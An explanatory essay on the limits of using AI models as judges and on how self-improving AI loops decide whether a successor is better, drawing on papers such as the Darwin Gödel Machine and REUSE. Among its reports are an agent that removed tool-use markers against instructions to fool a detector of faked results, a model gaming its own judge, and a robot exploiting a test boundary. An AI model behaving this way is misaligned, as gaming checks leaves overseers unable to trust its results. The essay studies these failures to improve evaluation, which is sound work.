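Testers often defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a high agreement rate guarantees very little. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81 per cent.

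Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and testers use its answers as the answer key. One model gets the same 80 questions right plus five more, and a better model gets the same 80 plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. When a model and the judge are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, so the key marks the model as correct. Under this key, the judge itself would score 100, the first model 95, and the better model 85.

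The effect also occurs with real models, though they don't differ this neatly. Llama 3 70B answers 79 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key, the ranking of the ten leading models of July 2024 changed considerably.

If a judge grades a share r of answers correctly, the average score it gives a model can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. It is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). When r is 85 per cent, the gap must exceed 30 points. A and B are two points apart, so guaranteeing their order would require r to be above 99 per cent.

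This is the worst case. The pattern of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time but made its mistakes at random, and its grades left the MMLU ranking almost unchanged.

### Correcting the judge with a sample of true grades

Testers can remove a judge's bias from an average without knowing what causes it. The judge grades a large set of answers, experts and the judge both grade a smaller random sample, and the testers calculate

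corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (true grade − judge's grade) on the sample.

For example, an AI judge might pass 86 per cent of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 500 other answers, the judge might pass 85 per cent and experts 80 per cent. Subtracting the 5-point difference from 86 gives a corrected score of 81 per cent.

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but a poor judge can make it noisier than the experts' grades alone. Testers therefore give the judge a weight λ:

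estimate = T + λ(J_large − J_sample),

where T is the average true grade in the sample, and J_large and J_sample are the judge's averages on the two sets. If the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, J_large has no random error. With n expert grades, or labels, the variance of the estimate is then

(Var(t) − 2λCov(t, j) + λ²Var(j))/n,

where t and j are the true grade and the judge's grade of a single answer. The variance is lowest when λ = Cov(t, j)/Var(j), and it then equals

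(1 − ρ²) × Var(t)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between t and j. Without the judge it would be Var(t)/n, so the judge can at best reduce the variance by the factor 1 − ρ².

| Correlation between judge and truth | Labels that give the precision of 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

More grades from the judge can't improve on these figures. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can either, if grades are pass or fail, the samples are random, and the method uses only the grades, not the content of the questions.

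### Why the saving stops at half

The correlation depends on how good the judge is compared with the model it grades. Let b be the model's true score, and g the share of its answers that the judge grades correctly. Dorner and colleagues prove that if

0.5 ≤ g ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most one half. In other words, if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the model is at the task, a tester who needed 1,000 labels will still need at least 500. Here is a sketch of the proof.

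1. Try to guess from the judge's verdict whether an answer is right. Following the verdict gives an error rate of 1 − g, which is at least 1 − b. Always guessing "right" gives exactly 1 − b. Always guessing "wrong", or reversing the verdict, is no better because b and g are at least one half. The best guess is therefore wrong at least 1 − b of the time.
2. Let r be the probability that an answer is right, given the verdict. The best guess is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller, and this is never more than 2r(1 − r). The average of r(1 − r) is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
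3. That average is also the variance in the true grade that the verdict leaves unexplained, which is (1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b).
4. Dividing by b(1 − b) gives 1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b). Since b is at most 1, this is at least one half.

The last step shows that the limit is often stricter than half. For a model that scores 80 per cent, like version A, 1/(2b) is 0.625, so the judge can reduce 1,000 labels to 625 at best. Even that requires the judge's mistakes to follow a favourable pattern. The model fails 20 tasks in 100, and the judge makes 20 grading mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers along with 20 right ones, so every answer it passes is right and only the rejected ones are in doubt.

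Judges' mistakes rarely follow such a favorable pattern. In the yes-or-no example, where the better model got right everything the judge did, using the judge would only reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 991.

Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings with real models. On MMLU, using a judge saved more than half of the labels only when the flagship models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge saved nearly half of the labels for some models, but never half. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped slightly, but the savings were still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it applies to newer models too.

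### When a judge can save more

The theorem doesn't apply if grading is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the maximum factor by which it can reduce the number of labels needed rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number needed from 1,000 to 50.

Tools, reference answers and extra time might all lower ε. A judge that can run a program doesn't have to work out whether it works by reading it. A reference answer can turn a hard question into a simple comparison, but an expert has to write it first, and the judge will repeat any mistake in it. The benefit of extra time is harder to predict because the model being tested can use extra time too. Dorner and colleagues mention easier grading as a way around their limit, but they didn't test judges with any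 of these aids. The limit is therefore a serious objection to using one chatbot to grade another's unaided answers, but a much weaker one when the judge can check the facts.

A judge also becomes less useful as the models it grades improve. Suppose a judge misgrades 5 per cent of answers. For a model that fails 20 per cent of tasks, ε is a quarter, and the sharper version of the limit, 2b/ε, is 6.4. Estimating the model's score with a standard error of one point would take 1,600 labels without the judge and at least 250 with it. A successor that fails only 4 per cent of tasks would need fewer labels either way, 384 without the judge and at least 200 with it, so the judge would reduce the number by less than half.

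Testers often only want to know which of two versions, A or B, is better. If the judge chooses between their answers, b is B's win rate, which is close to 50 per cent when the versions are similar. Any useful judge is right more often than that, so the theorem's condition fails. If the judge's mistakes favour neither version, the correlation in such a close contest is about 2g − 1, where g is how often the judge is right. A judge that is right 85 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.7 and still saves only about half of the labels, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time saves about four fifths.

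Testers can also have the judge grade A and B separately and correct the difference between their scores. Some of the judge's errors may then cancel, and the theorem sets no limit on the saving from this method. But the best weight λ can differ between pairs of models, so with three or more models the results may not fit into a single ranking.

Another way around the theorem is to accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. They estimate this range from the expert labels, so the method still needs experts. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or about 30 per cent when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

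### Passing a model with an imperfect judge

Sometimes testers need to show that a model fails less often than some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that allows for the judge's mistakes. If the judge flags a share u of the real failures and a share v of the good answers, it will flag

v + (u − v)α

of the answers from a model that is exactly at the limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, u = 90 per cent and v = 5 per cent, that is 13.5 per cent.

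The testers must estimate u and v from answers that experts have also graded, and the pass mark must allow for errors in those estimates. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and experts grade 200, of which 20 are failures. At the 5 per cent significance level, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 10.8 per cent of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.8 per cent. If the testers knew u and v exactly, the model could pass with a true failure rate of 9.3 per cent.

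With the 200 expert grades alone, the model would have to fail less than 6.5 per cent of the time, so in this example the 10,000 extra grades hardly help. A better judge would help more. Feng and colleagues calculate how good a judge must be for their test to beat the experts' grades alone.

### Bias that more comparisons can't reveal

All these corrections need some true grades. Without them, an evaluator might try to estimate the bias from the judge's own choices, for example by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, much as Chatbot Arena does for style. The predicted choice then depends on the gap in quality between two answers plus c times the gap in length, where c is the length bias.

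Xu and colleagues show that the judge's choices can't determine c, its bias toward length. If we add δ times each answer's length to its quality and subtract δ from c, all the predicted choices stay the same. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73 per cent of the time. The long answer may be better, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased, and both explanations fit perfectly. They checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c.

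Statistical software will still produce a value for c if quality and length are assumed to be unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 30 answers of known quality for which this assumption was true. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B identified 82 per cent of the five best answers, up from 50 per cent. But when longer answers really are better, the correction also removes real differences in quality. In their simulations, it began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length reached somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60.

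Testers can use at least ten answers of known quality to check whether the correction helps. They can also show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that any preference between them must be bias. They don't need either method for position bias, because they can show the judge any pair in both orders.

Chatbot Arena's adjustment for style has better data behind it, because each model writes answers of many lengths and the votes can show whether it wins more often with longer ones. The adjustment can still remove credit for real quality.

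### Corrections that erase real differences

Many testers instruct the judge to ignore presentation, which is worth trying because presentation can sway even strong judges. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared pairs of answers that differed only in whether they displayed citations, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9 per cent.

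Stricter instructions removed this preference but also stopped the judges from detecting real differences. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a necessary step in the argument. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose it 2 per cent of the time and Claude 11 per cent, and almost all their other verdicts were ties.

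The strictest instructions were a stress test that pushed the judges towards ties, so the size of that drop isn't typical. But a milder instruction to put correctness first also reduced Claude's rate to 71.5 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Flash's to 79 per cent. The usual check would not have revealed the problem, because the judges still chose correctly at least 93 per cent of the time when one answer was plainly wrong. If version B improves on A mostly by explaining its correct answers more fully, a judge with instructions like these could find no difference between them.

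Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost verdicts by splitting the judging into two steps. A model first rewrites each answer as a standard record, which omits citations but keeps the steps of the argument, and the judge then compares the records. The three commercial judges chose the complete answer in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, at more than five times the cost. However, the record lists any missing support, so much of the grading may already happen in the first step.

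## How a self-improving system decides that its successor is better

An AI judge's bias does more damage when its scores decide which version of a system to keep. In a self-improvement loop, a system proposes a change to itself, an evaluator scores the result, and the loop keeps or discards the change. The version it keeps then proposes the next change, so an evaluator that favours confident wrong answers can influence every later version.

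Designers have tried three ways to decide whether a self-improving system should keep a change: requiring a proof that the change helps, relying on benchmark scores, and letting the model grade itself.

### Demanding a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is a theoretical design that follows the first rule. One part of the machine works on its tasks while another searches for proofs about the machine's own code, using axioms that describe its hardware, software, environment and goal. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now has a higher expected payoff than continuing to search. If the axioms are true, it never accepts a change that lowers its expected payoff.

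Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to a real AI system cannot be proven to be improvements. For example, a new tool for running tests might help a programming agent in one setup and hinder it in another, depending on how its model was trained.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, identified a problem that remains even if proofs are easy to find. Suppose a system acts only when a formal theory T, such as standard arithmetic, proves that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The system can't foresee everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general argument:

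1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The system has to prove step 2 within T, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. If □φ means "T proves φ", Löb's theorem states that whenever T proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. T can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement, so the system would have to prove in advance that every possible action is safe. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

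The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much like the program that defeated the gate in Moser and colleagues' theorem. Let ψ be a sentence that T proves is equivalent to □ψ → φ, which means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because it can check its own finished proofs. From ψ and □ψ together it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
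2. We assumed that T proves □φ → φ. Combining the two, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

One way round the obstacle is for each system to use a stronger theory than its successor. If T₁ is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, a system that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But if the first system starts a hundred levels above T, its successors reach T after a hundred generations, and the method stops there. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved and left the case of uncertain reasoning open. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) later made progress on that case with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future probabilities,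 though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

A practical alternative is to keep the original proof checker outside the self-improvement loop. The successor must then submit a proof for each change, so nobody has to prove in advance that all its future proofs will be right. This works as long as the successor can't replace the checker.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a general test for improvement. Suppose program B is better than program A, and program C first runs some calculation and then answers exactly as B would. C is better than A if the calculation finishes, but not if it runs forever, because then C never answers. A test that could always determine whether C is better than A could therefore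 determine whether any calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The theorem applies to tests that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. It takes one line to prove that a program returning x + x doubles its input, and engineers have proved important properties of a whole compiler and an operating-system kernel. A gate could accept only programs that come with a valid proof of improvement, so that it never accepts a false improvement, though it would also reject some real ones.

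Statistical evidence is also unaffected. Running A and B on a random sample of tasks with a time limit can show that B probably succeeds more often, without settling the question for every possible program. For most AI systems, the practical obstacle to proof is more basic than either theorem, because nobody has a formal definition of, say, "better at law" for a proof to start from.

### Accepting a benchmark score

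The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one programming agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and the loop changes only the code around it. Each of its 80 rounds works as follows:

1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
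2. The parent examines logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a programming benchmark in several languages, a version that used o3-mini to attempt the tasks rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent and the original 14.2, so the gain fell from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on a small test.

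Keeping agents that score worse seems to help. A variant that always modified the best agent so far scored lower than the full method, reaching 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30 per cent on the Polyglot subset. If that difference is real, demanding an improvement at every step can lead to a worse final system. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But a SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and they report only one.

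Some improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The Polyglot agent improved much less with the same model, scoring 36.8 per cent compared with the original agent's 35.6. Zhang and colleagues present this as further evidence that the gains generalise, but a gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence.

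Zhang and colleagues also found a clear case of cheating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a test it had never run, so they set the loop to reduce this. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code added whenever the model really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it had faked the tool use. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers from the code, against instructions, which left the detector unable to catch faked results. Another agent scored only 1.67 but had actually reduced the problem, so a loop that always kept the higher score would have chosen the agent that cheated. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when they left it visible.

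### How a loop can appear to improve by luck

A loop can appear to make steady progress even if none of its proposals helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who audited 90 studies of self-improving systems, consider a loop that accepts every proposal that beats the current best score. They calculate that after 99 useless proposals with independent random errors, the loop will have accepted 4.2 on average, and its reported score will have risen by 2.51 standard errors. On our 500 tasks, where the standard error is 1.8 points, that is a rise of 4.5 points without any real improvement. As with the best of 27 variants, the rise would be smaller if the scores were correlated, at about 1.4 points for a correlation of 0.9.

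A further problem in real loops is that each proposal can draw on earlier scores from the same test. One system in the audit, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its success rate from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 tasks used during its evolution. On two benchmarks it hadn't used, it gained 10 and 13 points. The audit examined 114 studies in full, made up of the 90 and another 24 with looser claims. In 24 of the 114, the researchers themselves reported gains that carried over only partly or not at all.

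Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule that is stricter than comparing scores but doesn't demand a proof. Their method, REUSE, tells the proposing system only whether a change was accepted, never the scores. It then runs a paired test, like the one for A and B, and accepts a change only if the result is very unlikely to be luck. The permitted chance of error for each comparison is

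δ = α × w × v/(C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)),

where

- α is the permitted chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run;
- t is the current round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, and K is the number of candidates per round;
- C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds produced an accepted change;
- w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) share out the error budget so that it never runs out.

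The denominator covers every history of decisions that the proposer could have seen. The chance that any accepted change is not a real improvement therefore stays below α, whatever the proposer learned from those decisions, as long as the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter.

The drawback of REUSE is that later rounds require stronger evidence. If two versions disagree on a share d of n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d × ln(2/δ)/n). With one candidate per round, α of 5 per cent, disagreement on a tenth of the tasks and 10,000 tasks, the smallest detectable gain is 1.0 point in the first round and 2.6 points in the hundredth, if the loop has accepted five changes by then. With 500 tasks, it starts at 4.5 points, more than twice B's lead. Sun and colleagues show that some such increase is unavoidable for a broad class of rules.

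The acceptance rule REUSE was tested on loops in which a small language model adjusted a program that classifies types of forest. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes were false improvements, whereas REUSE accepted none. The final programs were about as good as those from the best rival methods, so the false acceptances apparently did little harm. The setting was also favourable, because the test sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples that were easy to evaluate, and few developers have that many realistic tasks for an AI agent.

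### Better at the task, or better at improving

Even a system that has really improved on a benchmark may not be better at producing the next version. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is, because modifying an agent's code is itself a programming task. Researchers can test this directly by giving an old and a new version the same starting system and budget, then comparing the successors they produce.

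Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why watching one self-improvement loop isn't enough to tell whether a new version is better at improving systems. Suppose any version can raise system X's score by 0.1 and system Y's by 0.8. If an old version works on X and a new version works on Y, their gains will differ by 0.7, although neither is better at improving systems. Gains can also shrink near a benchmark's ceiling even if the system making the changes keeps getting better.

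Of the 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improver, only four compared old and new from identical starting points with equal budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. A separate study, AIDE², compared an improver discovered by the loop with one designed by people. AIDE² reports final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 and calls the result inconclusive. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more complete runs of the loop. For most published loops, readers therefore can't tell whether the method works reliably or only worked once.

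### Letting the model grade itself

Self-rewarding training removes the outside test. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt and grade them itself. They then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest and repeated the process with the new model. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers, had risen from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent, and its grades matched human preferences slightly better. But its answers had more than doubled in length, and another language model judged the comparisons, so part of the gain may have come from a bias toward longer answers.

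A self-improving system can reward its own mistakes when the same model produces and grades the answers. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers on self-improvement cites a study in which training with rewards based on a model's confidence reinforced the mistakes the model was surest of.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an extreme case in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of outputs that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed at 20 per cent. By the end, at least 74 per cent of the outputs passed but did not match the key. Judges from other model families, and even a strict panel of three, accepted many of the same errors.

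Bringing in another company's model as an outside judge may therefore not be enough. In the audit's model of this problem,

measured gain − true gain = λ × (increase in the first judge's bias),

where λ is the share of that bias that the outside judge has too. If the first judge's pass rate rises by 22 points with no real improvement, an outside judge with a λ of one half will report a gain of 11 points. The only way to estimate λ is to compare the judges with something that doesn't share their errors, such as a program that checks the answers or an independent set of expert grades.

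### Four kinds of evaluator

Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by how reliable they are.

| Evaluator | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | proof checkers, type systems | apply to few tasks |
| Execution tests | unit tests, compilers, benchmarks | wrong answers can pass |
| Learned judges | language models as judges, reward models | limited by their own ability |
| Intrinsic signals | the model's confidence, agreement between its answers | easiest to game |

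They observe that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvements use evaluators near the top, but they call this "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law. That caution is justified, because the fields with the best checkers, mathematics and programming, also have plentiful training data and allow millions of attempts that each take little compute. A better evaluator may therefore be only part of the reason that systems improve faster in those fields.

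A place near the top doesn't guarantee a good evaluator either. The audit describes a robot that learned skills in a loop and kept a new skill only if it passed replays, trials in new scenes and a separate task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never succeeded at its target task. One test checked whether the robot had reached inside a sphere around an object, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on the surface.

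Chen, Wang and Qu cite the Mirror Loop study for the bottom of the ranking. In that study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of change from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent. When the researchers added a single verification step in the third round, the answers began changing more again. The survey treats this as evidence that self-criticism without outside information produces rewording instead of progress. But the study measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved, and an answer that was already good should also change less and less. The recovery after the verification step is more informative because it shows that the models could still revise their answers when they had new information.

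### Training on one's own output

Many self-improving systems also generate their own training data, and researchers disagree about whether this eventually ruins them. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported in Nature that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare kinds of content first and eventually degenerate, a process called model collapse. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of the original texts concern a rare disease, and each generation learns only from 100 texts that the previous one wrote. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 contain nothing on the disease, in which case no later generation can learn about it.

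An evaluation made up of common tasks wouldn't detect the loss of rarely used knowledge. A successor could do slightly better on everyday questions and be promoted even though it had lost its knowledge of a rare disease.

Optimists reply that collapse is an engineering problem. Developers can keep adding real data, filter out bad examples, and tie rewards to something outside the model. In the example, a few of the original texts in each generation's training data would be enough to bring the disease back. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, but that no practical system needs to run that way. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much outside information is enough, which remains unknown. The theoretical results on closed loops are weak evidence that systems with regular outside checks will collapse.

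### Strong checks and better checkers

In programming and mathematics, self-improving systems can get plenty of feedback from outside themselves. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes changes to programs and keeps those that score well on automatic tests. It has found faster matrix calculations and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres. A clock can measure whether a calculation is faster, so no language model has to judge it. These results are strong evidence that AI can improve parts of its own infrastructure without human judgement at each step, but they don't show that a whole successor is better.

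Developers can also improve the evaluators. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness that helps a language model write programs to check the work of AI agents. When the same model was used with each harness, its checkers agreed with the official verdicts more often than checkers from seven other harnesses on all four benchmarks tested. On τ²-bench, its agreement score was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of the other harnesses, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

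Benchmarks' official verdicts can be wrong too. τ²-bench failed Claude for finding a better solution to a flight booking, and a checker that followed its rules perfectly would have made the same mistake. SWE-bench Verified still had 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions a year after experts reviewed it.

### When the evaluator evolves too

If better evaluators allow more improvement, a loop could try to improve its agents and evaluators together. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. The search runs in stages, each with one fixed evaluator so that every agent faces the same standard. During a stage, the loop also develops possible replacements for the evaluator. At the end, these candidates and the current evaluator grade a fixed set of work with known verdicts, such as proofs that people have marked. The most accurate one becomes the evaluator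 for the next stage, and the loop deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

The fixed set, which the paper calls an anchor, limits how far an evaluator can drift. If the loop estimates each evaluator's accuracy on the anchor to within η, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than its predecessor.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the evolved agent scored 82.1 per cent on held-out tasks, compared with 75 per cent for an agent from a similar search without an evolving evaluator. Adding an AI code reviewer to ordinary tests may well have helped, but the difference may also be due to chance. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 112. If each agent made 112 attempts, the evolved agent succeeded on eight more, which would not be statistically significant in an unpaired test.

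The results are harder to interpret where no program can check the work. Iacob and colleagues report that a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the evolved system's scientific papers, compared with 21.8 per cent of the comparison system's. All four accepted more papers from the evolved system, but one accepted 5 per cent of them and another 86 per cent. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the results show that the evolved system was better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether its science was better.

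These reviewers were anchored to papers with known accept-or-reject decisions, but accuracy on those papers doesn't guarantee accuracy on AI-written ones. In the comparison system, the evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To close this gap, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, and the resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. However, equal rates are right only if the two kinds are equally good, and the study had no trusted verdicts on the AI-written papers.

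For mathematical proofs, the evolved system scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. One of the three AI graders had evolved alongside the evolved system. Without that grader, the evolved system no longer led, scoring 4.03 to the human-designed system's 4.08.

When the evaluator evolves too, progress therefore seems to be limited by the anchor, the fixed outside reference, rather than by the evaluator. That can still be a large gain, because a few hundred human grades might guide a search through many thousands of outputs. But an anchor, like any other benchmark, becomes less reliable as the loop keeps selecting winners on it, and it is a poor guide to work that is better than anything it contains. Loops without an anchor lack even this check. In the audit, 14 of the 90 studies let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those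 14 reported no fixed outside reference.

People can add new verdicts to the anchor as the system improves, but they then have to grade the newest and most difficult work. If an AI judge does most of that grading and is no more accurate than the system it grades, it can at most halve the number of labels people have to provide.

A good anchor also doesn't show whether a loop is still working on the right problem. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "frame lock-in" for the failure in which a loop with an honest evaluator and real gains keeps pursuing a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. They cite a test of twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. The models were consistently too optimistic. Even reliable ratings would help only with choosing among existing proposals. If a loop wasn't set up to look for a better question, no low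 score would show that it had missed one.
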